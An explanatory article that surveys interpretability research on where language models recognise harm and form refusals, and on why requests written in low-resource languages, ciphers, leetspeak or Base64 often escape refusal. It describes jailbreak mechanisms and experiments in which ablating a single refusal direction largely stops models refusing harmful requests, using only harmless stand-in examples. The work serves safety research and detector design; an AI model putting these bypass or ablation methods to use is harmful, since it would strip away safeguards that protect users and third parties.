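# Where a language model recognises harm, and where it decodes transformed input

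## What happens inside a model before it refuses a request?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which gives it most of its abilities. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse when someone asks for help with a fraud or a weapon. How often it refuses harmful requests depends on how they are written. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the same harmful requests in fourteen languages. It complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Other researchers have measured gaps for unusual scripts and simple ciphers.

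A transformed input is a request whose written form has changed but whose meaning has not, and decoding it means recovering that meaning. It is puzzling that a model would answer a harmful request in Yoruba instead of refusing it, because a useful answer seems to require decoding the request first. One proposed explanation is that the meaning may emerge only in layers that come after those able to recognise it as harmful. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of what a layer does and how reliable the tools for examining layers are.

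### From text to the first output token

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces non-experts to the inside of a model with a harmless prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". A competent model produces "Rome" in one forward pass, a single run of the input through all the model's layers.

Before the first layer, software splits the text into tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary. Short common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a table. In the smallest version of Llama-2, an older Meta model, the table has 32,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. If "Colosseum" is misspelled, the lookup returns different vectors, which may not resemble the usual ones.

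The vector at each token position is the start of that position's residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Llama-2 has 32 layers in its smallest version and 80 in its largest, and each layer makes two additions. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then (leaving out some rescaling)

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

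The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between positions. Each position has a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector. The update at position $t$ is a weighted sum of the value vectors, and the weight on position $s$ grows with $q_t \cdot k_s$. This is how the state at "of" comes to hold information about the Colosseum. The feed-forward part, $\mathrm{MLP}$ (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits this part with much of the recall of facts. Here, those facts would include the city the Colosseum stands in.

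After the last layer, $L$, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_L).$$

"Rome" comes out on top. For a longer answer, software appends the new token to the input and runs the model again.

### Depth and position

We can picture the forward pass as a grid, with one row for each token and one column for each layer. The timing argument is about depth, so "late" means in a deep layer, regardless of the token's position in the sentence.

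A causal mask lets each position in a language model draw on itself and earlier positions, but not later ones, so the model's state at any word is the same whatever follows it. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, only the last position has access to the whole input. Researchers therefore take many of their measurements there. In a chat model, the last positions hold a few template markers that software adds after the user's request, the last of which open the assistant's turn. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines the model's state at these post-instruction positions, where the request is complete and the response has not begun.

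Within a single forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 10 cannot use what layer 20 computes. Running the model again for the next token only partly lifts this limit, because the new token also starts at the first layer, and at each layer its attention reaches only the states that earlier positions had at that same depth. Only the generated token carries information from the last layer back to the first. A meaning that emerges at layer 20 can still affect layers 21 and up, so how much this one-way order matters depends on which layers a refusal requires.

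Refusals tend to show themselves early in the output, since many open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Wang and colleagues use this to score refusal without generating a full response. They collect the set $R$ of tokens with which refusals typically begin in each language, and compute from the first output token's probabilities

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \sum_{t \in R} p_t \;-\; \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t.$$

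The score is positive when refusal openings account for more than half of the probability. It cannot detect a response that opens with an apology and then complies.

### Reading a state

The simplest instrument is the logit lens. The unembedding matrix normally applies only to the last layer, but states have the same size at every depth, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying it earlier:

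$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

This ranks the tokens that layer $\ell$ favours. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 a list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with "fleur" and a blank for its translation. The last layer correctly ranked "花" first. In the middle layers, the top token was the English word "flower", which was not in the prompt.

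The logit lens works only if a middle layer stores information in the format that the output layer uses, and often it doesn't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens yielded nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model. So when no sensible word appears at layer 12, the meaning may be missing or may be stored in another format. The paper's tuned lens addresses this by learning a correction for each layer that brings its reading as close as possible to the final output. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because a lens trained to predict the final Chinese word would tend to hide an English one in earlier layers.

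A linear probe can look for any property that a researcher has labels for, including ones with no single word attached. The researcher records $h_\ell$ for many labelled inputs, say sentences about food and sentences about trains, and fits weights $W$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

predicts the label, where $g$ converts the result into a class probability. High accuracy on fresh sentences means that a weighted sum of the state's numbers is enough to read the property. Fitting one probe per layer gives a curve over depth, and many claims of the form "the model separates X from Y by layer 15" rest on such a curve. The probe may, however, have latched on to something that merely goes along with the label. As a check, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task: train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy. A low score is ambiguous in its own way,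 since the information may be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Difference of means needs no training at all. A researcher averages the states for two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, and subtracts:

$$v_\ell = \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid A) - \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid B).$$

The product $h_\ell \cdot v_\ell$ then measures how far a new state lies along that direction. Arditi and colleagues computed such vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for each layer and post-instruction position, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set. The vector also includes any other differences between the two sets, such as topic, length or phrasing. A well-trained model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, so subtraction alone cannot separate a harmfulness direction (along which harmful and harmless requests differ) from a refusal direction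 (which produces or suppresses the refusal itself), and some papers use one vector for both.

Sparse autoencoders start without labels. They are small auxiliary networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx Dz, \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The second term pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $D$ is a feature, and a researcher names it after the texts that activate it, though the name can be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "starts with S" that does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. They also note that two runs from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features, so a single feature is weak evidence.

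### Changing a state

All the instruments so far observe. To find out what a state does, a researcher has to alter it and watch the output.

With a direction $v$ in hand, there are two obvious alterations. Adding it pushes the state along $v$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$, and ablation removes whatever part of the state already lies along $v$, which is to say its projection on $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v, \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

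In two dimensions, ablating $v = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer but ablated it at every layer and position, because a later layer could otherwise reintroduce it. When they added the vector, a version of Google's Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

A result like that shows that the direction can influence refusal, but not that it is the whole mechanism, because pushing activations along it can disturb several features at once. A direction may also contribute to refusal even if ablating it leaves refusal unchanged, since the same information may reach the output by another route.

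Activation patching replaces an internal state rather than adjusting it. Lincroft and colleagues ran the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and saved its internal states. They then ran the Colosseum prompt, replaced the state at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the run continue. When they copied the layer 20 state at "Tower", the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for that state, so the top-ranked word poorly predicted the effect of the patch.

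The difference between the two prompts determines what patching tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a prompt about the Colosseum. Swapping in states from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while swapping in states from an Italian version of the original prompt shows where it handles the language. This makes patching useful for studying transformed input, because one can keep the meaning fixed and vary the form.

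The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the state is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The results can disagree when either of two components can do the job alone, because each is sufficient but disabling one changes nothing. Real models contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that a copied state may not fit its new context and may push the network into conditions that never occur in ordinary use.

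### Readable information need not be in use

If a probe at layer 12 can distinguish harmful ciphered requests from harmless ones, the model's state at that layer differs between the two. Later layers may not use that difference, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model has recognised the harm.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a task where the model answers true or false. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%, though chance alone would give far less. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe favoured and 1% for random features. On five resamples of the data,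 the contrast was smaller (10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%), but the order was the same. These results come from one probe at one layer of one model, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one test setting, a probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had output a wrong one. Guessing among the roughly fifty candidates would be right about 2% of the time.

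A layer can also affect a model's output even when probes can decode little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Patching states in the middle layers changed the models' counts, although probes could decode little about the count there. At the last layer, probes decoded the count well, but patching had no effect. Probing alone can therefore lead researchers to overstate or understate a layer's role, and the most valuable claims combine probing with an intervention such as patching.

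### Kinds of transformed input

The table shows one harmless question, "Where is the library?", in the forms discussed here. A low-resource language is one with little text in the training data.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into a low-resource language | The words and grammar | Níbo ni ilé ìkàwé wà? (Yoruba) |
| Informal romanisation | The script, with spelling by habit | ayn el maktaba? (Arabizi, for أين المكتبة؟) |
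| Transliteration by rule | The script, by a fixed mapping | pustakAlaya kahA.N hai? (ITRANS, for पुस्तकालय कहाँ है?) |
| Letter substitution | Some letters become digits | Wh3r3 is th3 libr4ry? (leetspeak) |
| Misspelling | The order or choice of letters | Wehre is teh libary? |
| Cipher | Every letter | Jurer vf gur yvoenel? |

In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) chose Arabizi, ITRANS and leetspeak because each rules out a possible explanation for failure. Many people write Arabic online in Arabizi, but it has no standard spelling, so a model can only have learned it from examples. ITRANS follows a fixed mapping, so in principle a model could work it out without having seen much romanised Hindi, though a given model may not have learned to do so. Leetspeak is still English, so a weak grasp of the language can't explain a failure.

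The inquiry goes back to *Jailbroken*, in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They observed that general training draws on far more varied text than safety training does, so a model can follow some forms of input for which it never learned to refuse. They called this mismatched generalisation. Their main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. Large models had learned it in general training, but safety training probably did not include it. They also warned that larger models could widen the mismatch unless safety training broadened as their abilities grew. Their argument concerns what the training data covered and does not identify where in the forward pass a refusal fails to form.

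## How could a request be decoded too late to be refused?

According to the late-decoding hypothesis, the model fails to refuse because it decodes the request only after the last layer that could have detected the harm.

### The argument

Adding an index $t$ for the token position to the residual stream $h_\ell$ puts the one-way order of the layers in a single line:

$$h_{\ell,t} = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t}).$$

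That is how a standard transformer works, and almost all language models are transformers. Each layer has its own weights, which is why the function $f$ has a subscript. Suppose training has given layer 12 a harm detector, meaning weights that respond to harmful content and add a signal that later layers turn into a refusal. Layer 25 has no copy of this detector, so it can detect harm only if training also built one there.

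Let $D$ be the layer at which the meaning of the request first appears, and $H$ the last layer that contains a harm detector. If $D > H$, the meaning cannot reach any detector in that forward pass.

A longer prompt does not get around this limit, because extra tokens add positions, not layers. Extra text can lower $D$, for instance by including examples of the cipher that let the model decode sooner, but only generated text gets around the limit itself.

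### An example with invented numbers

Suppose developers trained a 32-layer model to decline questions about libraries, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. The detectors that respond to libraries are in layers 8 to 14. The meaning of plain text is available at layer 5, but the meaning of transformed text is not available until layer 18.

For "Where is the library?", the meaning is present at layer 5, the detectors respond between layers 8 and 14, and the remaining layers produce "I'm sorry". For the ciphered version, "Jurer vf gur yvoenel?", layers 8 to 14 receive only fragments of letters and perhaps some sign that the text is a cipher, so the detectors do not respond. The meaning emerges at layer 18, and because the 14 layers after that contain no detectors, the model gives directions to the library.

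Now ask the model to write out the decoded question before answering it. The late layers generate "Where", "is", "the" and "library", and each word enters the next pass at layer 1 as ordinary English. Its meaning is available at layer 5, the detectors respond, and the model can decline. (Decoding first did raise refusal in most of the combinations of model and script that Bin Safi tried.)

An answer such as "The library is on Main Street" is also plain English, so the detectors should respond to the model's own words partway through the answer. Late decoding can therefore explain the lack of a refusal only if refusals rarely start once an answer is under way, or if the model answers in the cipher too.

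### How firm are the premises?

The most doubtful premise is that no harm detector exists after layer $H$. Training can still build similar detectors at several depths even though each layer has its own weights, and telling harmful from harmless is a coarse distinction that many layers might learn.

There is some evidence, though, that a refusal has to start before the later layers. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) describes copying internal states between runs in which a model refused and runs in which it answered. Inserting states from refusing runs restored refusal at a rate of 0.45 at layer 16, 0.02 at layer 22 and zero at layer 26. Copying states in the opposite direction released answers at a rate of about 0.6 at all three layers. Late changes could therefore still undo a refusal but could hardly ever start one. The layer 16 result is fragile. In one comparison, copying states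 at four token positions instead of three removed all the restored refusals.

A deadline also appears in models that judge an image and a request together. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked such models whether combinations like a red traffic light and "Can I cross now?" were safe. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model wrongly judged an unsafe image safe, it could still answer a factual question about the hazard. The verdict reached the final token fairly abruptly, 54% to 70% of the way through the layers. Strengthening attention to the relevant parts of the image before that point recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, while doing so in later layers recovered one. The task was a yes-or-no safety judgement, which models may not compute in the same way as a refusal.

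*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that suppressing refusal in later layers had the largest effect on whether models declined to answer. But those layers could be passing along a decision that began in earlier layers, so the result does not show that they can recognise harm independently.

The other simplification is that the model decodes a request's meaning all at once. In the invented model, a third of the meaning might instead be present at layer 10, two thirds at layer 14 and all of it at layer 18. The detectors could then respond to part of the meaning, so refusals would become rarer without disappearing. That fits real refusal rates better than a hard cut-off does, although a hard cut-off would give the same average refusal rate if the model decoded some requests sooner than others.

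### "Hopping Too Late"

The best-studied example of a result that comes too late to be used is in questions that combine two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested six open models on queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to retrieve John Lennon, whom the prompt never names, and then Yoko Ono.

To find out when each name emerges, the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a second prompt that gets the model to describe what the state encodes. They could read the intermediate name at the word that ends the first step (here, "Imagine") in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The final answer emerged later, at the last token.

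Biran and colleagues looked at two-step queries that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. In Llama-3-8B, the name that answers the first step emerged at layer 11.9 on average in these failures, compared with 8.9 in the successes. In two of the six models, however, the name appeared slightly earlier in the failures. Biran and colleagues suggest that by the time a model finishes the first step, the layers holding the fact for the second step may have already run.

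They tested this with back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the state at some layer.
2. Run the same prompt again and insert the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the run continue, so the result passes through the intervening layers a second time.

At least one choice of layers produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the position.

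Counting a success when at least one pair of layers works is a generous standard, because a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer. Picking the successful pair requires knowing the answer, so Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to run a model. A success may also occur because the earlier layers hold a fact that the later ones lack, or just because the model benefits from more computation.

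### Later work on results that arrive late

A model can also work out a word's meaning too late to use it, which is a closer parallel to late decoding. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct short passages such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank" and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature. Adding unrelated sentences to the prompt made the right sense of "bank" emerge later, and accuracy fell. Blocking attention to the fishing clue reduced accuracy only when it was done in roughly the first half of the layers. They conclude that information passes from "bank" to the question's tokens during a critical window, and that refining the word's meaning after that window doesn't change the answer.

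Models that accept both images and text tend to answer the same question better from text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that image states come to resemble the matching text states only in later layers, after later tokens have already drawn on them. Back-patching these late image states into earlier layers raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. Back-patching the text versions gave a smaller gain in roughly 79% of cases, so extra computation probably does not explain the whole improvement. However, *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that inserting early image states directly into later layers improved performance in PaliGemma2-10B, which suggests image states can be usable early, at least in some models.

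The steps can also appear out of order in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that combine up to four facts. On four-fact questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate name only at layer 5.6. They did not see this inversion with two facts. A harm detector might likewise respond to a few suggestive fragments before the model has decoded the whole sentence, in which case $D$ would not be a strict deadline.

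Several groups have tried to remove the one-way limit. *Back Attention* (2025) gives lower layers access to the states of higher ones, which improved accuracy in four existing models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a looped model, which runs the same layers more than once, so a fact stored in any of them is available again on the next pass. But *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that looping alone left accuracy far from perfect, because the intermediate result returned in a form the early layers could not use well. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, fed the intermediate result back as a token embedding, the form in which words normally enter a model. Two of their three designs answered unfamiliar two-step questions almost perfectly when training covered only the answers. When they trained on every token, as developers normally do,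 accuracy rose and then declined.

Making standard models larger has not yet removed the difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that such models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, can barely combine two facts without writing out the first.

The looping results suggest that a state taken from layer 18 may be unusable at layer 8, whereas a written-out word enters at layer 1 in the usual form. Back-patching a transformed request could therefore fail to restore refusal even if the model had decoded the request late.

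### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model never decodes the text. It would then have no harmful meaning to recognise, and its output should be off topic or a guess. Bin Safi attributes a similar view to Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), who think models appear safe on non-English input because they fail to understand it.

The model might instead decode the request on time but represent its harm too weakly. With invented numbers again, a refusal might require the state to move four units along the harmfulness direction. The request might move it five units in English but only two in translation.

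A third possibility is that the model recognises the harm normally, but this recognition does not trigger a refusal. Bin Safi cites Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) for this account of low-resource languages. A model can certainly recognise harm without refusing. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes two cases in which a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a prompt as harmful, yet skipping or running a single later layer changed whether the model refused. Another 170 refusals did not change, so such reversals may be uncommon.

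Refusal of transformed input may also depend on a different mechanism that safety training has developed less fully. When Bin Safi removed the English refusal direction from Llama-3.2-3B, the model complied with 22% to 30% of the English requests it had refused, but with at most 2% of the leetspeak ones, so the leetspeak refusals depended on something else.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and which apply may depend on the transformation. For example, a model might decode misspellings late and never decode an unusual cipher.

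The table lists what each explanation predicts when a model has failed to refuse a transformed request. In a comprehension test, the model must identify what the text means without responding to it.

| Explanation | Harm probe by depth | Comprehension test | Back-patching | Adding the refusal direction | Writing out the decoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late decoding | Separates harmful from harmless only in later layers | Pass | Restores refusal, if early layers can use the late state | Refusal | Restores refusal |
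| Never decoded | No separation | Fail | No effect | Refusal | No effect, since the written text is wrong |
| Harm too weak | Separates at the usual depth, by a smaller margin | Pass | Little effect, unless later layers strengthen the signal | Refusal, after a smaller push | Restores refusal |
| Harm recognised but refusal not triggered | Separates as in plain text | Pass | Little effect | Refusal | Restores refusal |
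| Different mechanism | A new probe separates; one fitted to plain text may not | Pass | No clear prediction | Weaker effect | Restores refusal |

### Tests that cannot tell the explanations apart

Writing out the decoded text gives the same result under four of the five explanations, because it turns the transformed request into a plain one. That removes the problem whether the cause was timing, weakness or a broken link to refusal. Adding the refusal direction is even less informative. Arditi and colleagues used it to make a model decline a question about yoga, so it can produce a refusal even when the request is harmless. Only the different-mechanism explanation gives a reason to expect adding the direction to work poorly.

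A comprehension test can identify text that the model never decodes. But passing the test does not show at which layer the meaning appeared, and the question may prompt decoding that the model would not do when simply responding to the text. Bin Safi notes that the representation behind a correct multiple-choice answer need not be the one that drives refusal.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone cannot distinguish a damaged harm signal from an intact one that the model fails to use, and that the two problems need opposite remedies. A damaged signal calls for more or better safety data, whereas if the signal is intact but unused, the step that reads it needs repair.

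Probing harm layer by layer is more useful, but a weak signal can look like a late one. Suppose a probe needs six units of signal to separate harmful from harmless requests. If the signal grows by one unit per layer in plain text and half a unit in transformed text, the probe succeeds at layer 6 on plain text and layer 12 on transformed text, even though the model may have decoded both on time. A second probe, for the topic of the request, would help distinguish these cases. If the model decodes the request late, the topic should also become readable late, whereas if the harm signal is only weak, the topic could still be readable at the usual depth.

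### Has anyone back-patched a refusal?

No published study appears to have copied a transformed request's state from a late layer to an earlier one and measured whether the model then refused. The closest experiments copy states from a plain-text run instead.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) identified an attention component in the middle layers, called a gate, that helps start refusal. When harmful prompts were written in a substitution cipher, the harm signal at the gate was no higher than for harmless prompts. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the signal rose only in deeper layers. Copying in the gate's activation from the plain-text version produced 58 refusals in 120 attempts, compared with none under the cipher alone. These refusals were counted automatically, and no human checked the count. In Qwen3-8B the same procedure produced no refusals, but that model had refused only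 9 of the 120 plain-text prompts, so there was little refusal to restore.

The pattern in Phi-4-mini is what late decoding would produce, but it is not decisive evidence. The inserted activation supplies a signal that the ciphered run may never have produced at any depth, so the experiment would probably have worked just as well if the model had never decoded the text. Frank leaves open whether the deeper signal reflects recovered meaning or is a by-product of processing a cipher.

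Bin Safi copied the state at the final position from the run on the original-script request into the same layer of the run on the rewritten request. The state from an unrelated harmful request restored refusal about as well as the state from the matching one. The patch therefore seems to have carried a general signal of harm or refusal that depended little on what the particular request meant.

Back-patching would not need states from another run, since everything it inserts comes from the model's own processing of the transformed text. It would need stricter controls than the factual version, because a disturbed model could easily produce a refusal by accident but is unlikely to produce "Yoko Ono" that way. With 496 pairs of layers to try, some pair might produce a refusal for almost any prompt. Researchers would have to choose the pair on one set of requests, test it on another, and check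 that harmless requests in the same cipher still get answers.

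## In which layers is harm recognised in plain text?

Much of the research on this question grew out of a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues. They showed that ablating a single direction in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers did not choose the layer each direction came from by looking for where the model recognises harm, so it may not be the layer where that happens.

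Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate vector whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful validation prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model lean towards refusing harmless prompts. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because ablating a direction near the output might only block the word "I", which starts many refusals.

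The best vectors came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 14 of 28 in Gemma-7B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen-72B. Even within the Llama-2 family, the best vector came from 65% of the way through the 13-billion-parameter model and 26% of the way through the 70-billion-parameter one. The positions vary so much that several layers probably worked almost equally well. A researcher can control refusal from these layers, but a model may recognise harm well before them.

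Refusal also involves more than one direction. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) cites three later studies that found refusal has several dimensions. Bin Safi's leetspeak results fit this, since Llama-3.2-3B kept refusing leetspeak requests after its English refusal direction was removed.

### Separating harm from refusal

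In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished the harm signal from the refusal signal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They recorded the model's state at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template markers. They then checked whether the state for each request was closer to the typical state for refused harmful requests or to that for answered harmless ones.

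At the last instruction token, states grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered still lay near other harmful requests. At the last prompt token, states grouped by whether the model refused, and the same request lay near the harmless ones that the model answered. In a blog post about the work, the team add that no neighbouring position showed the grouping by harm. They also found that models refused much less often when the template markers after the instruction were deleted, which suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those markers.

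Each position yields its own direction, and the two are nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between them in Llama-2 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar value, 0.16, in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so steering alone can't show that one of them represents harm.

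The reply inversion task separates recognising harm from refusing by changing what the reply means. After the request, the researchers ask whether it could cause harm and tell the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the model agrees to harmless requests and refuses harmful ones.

| Request | Usual reply | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
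|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the reply as a change of judgement would. The cake result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is itself close to a refusal, and a push towards refusing words could hide a change of judgement. A reader of the blog post raised the related concern that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The team replied that the direction may elicit refusing words rather than a decision to decline.

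The harmful request gives a better test. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". Adding it produced "No" instead, which is consistent with the direction promoting words of refusal whether or not the model judges the request harmful.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of harm more than the refusal direction does. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that refusal tracked harm in two of its four models and broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

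The timing argument therefore depends on token position as well as layer. A probe at the last prompt token may partly measure the refusal forming there, so its results across layers can make harm recognition appear to happen later than it does.

### Removing the signal one layer at a time

Aziz and colleagues measured which layers refusal depends on. They computed a difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts, pooled across ten widely used languages. Pooling is reasonable because refusal directions transfer well between languages. They then removed this direction from one layer at a time, at every token position and throughout generation, and counted how many harmful requests the model still refused.

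Removing the direction reduced refusal most at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (54% of the way through), layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (48%) and layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (31%). In the middle layers, removing it reduced refusal to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. Refusal stayed far higher when the direction was removed much earlier or much later.

We would expect a signal to matter only in a middle band of layers if the model recognises harm there. If researchers remove the direction too early, later layers can still add the signal, and if they remove it too late, the signal has already had its effect. However, Aziz and colleagues took their harmfulness direction from the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that states group by behaviour. The direction may therefore partly represent refusal.

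The result also supports, but doesn't prove, the most doubtful premise of late decoding, that no harm detector exists after some layer $H$. Removing one direction at layer 10 of Llama should leave most of the request's meaning in place. If layers 11 to 32 had strong detectors, they could recognise the harm again and the model would still refuse, but it mostly didn't. The later layers therefore seem to depend heavily on the earlier signal, at least in ordinary text. However, the ablation may also have removed information that a later detector needed.

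### Where in the sentence the signal forms

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, examined layer depth and token position together. They paired questions that differed in one word, one asking how to make something dangerous and the other how to make a cake. They copied the model's internal states from the harmful run into the harmless one, three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused to answer the cake question.

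Copying at the harmful word worked even in shallow layers, as expected, because it amounts to swapping the word. The next token, which was only a question mark in the example, is more informative. Copying its shallow states had little effect, but copying its middle-layer states had the strongest effect of any position after the harmful word. The middle layers must therefore have brought in information about the harmful word and formed a representation there that could start a refusal. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last one.

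Averaged over 40 pairs in Qwen2.5-3B, the effective layers again got deeper as the tokens got further from the harmful word. In a larger test on Llama-3.2-3B, copying the states of a single token just after the harmful word caused refusal in more than 60% of cases at the best layers, while copying the last token's states caused it in about 30%. Measuring only the last token would therefore miss the strongest part of the signal.

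Hu and colleagues used these results to choose layers 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B for a jailbreak detector. Both ranges include the layer where Aziz and colleagues found that ablation worked best. The agreement is encouraging because one method removes a signal and the other inserts it. But the ranges are rough, and the detector worked nearly as well with several neighbouring ranges.

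Their detector also shows that a model can register harm at one token position and lose the refusal at another. One type of attack appends a computer-optimised string to the request. Because of the causal mask, the string cannot change the states at earlier tokens, but it can change the state at the last one. A fixed direction at the last token caught 0% of these prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the detector, which examines every position, caught 88% and 85%. Part of that gap may exist because the detector is a more powerful classifier.

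### Does recognition happen all at once?

Mohammad's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a more gradual process. Mohammad fitted a harm direction at each layer and measured how far the last token's state lay along it. This value rose steadily with depth for harmful prompts, but stayed flat or went up and down for harmless ones. A detector called HERALD classifies prompts by how the value changes across layers, including its slope and the layer where it starts to rise. On OLMo2-7B, HERALD's F1 score, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms, averaged 89.3 out of 100 across eight benchmarks.

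Mohammad interprets the rising curve to mean that surface form appears early and intent becomes clear later. If so, there may be no single layer at which a model recognises harm, and late decoding would weaken refusals gradually. But the curve could rise for other reasons. States usually grow longer with depth, which can increase the distance between harmful and harmless prompts even if they become no easier to tell apart. Each layer also has its own fitted direction, so a value of 8 at layer 20 need not mean twice as much recognition as a value of 4 at layer 10. The measurements come from the last token, where a growing refusal could contribute to the rise.

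### From recognition to refusal

*SafeDepth* studies models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. Skipping layers is also a good way to find out what they do. A probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16 of 32. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

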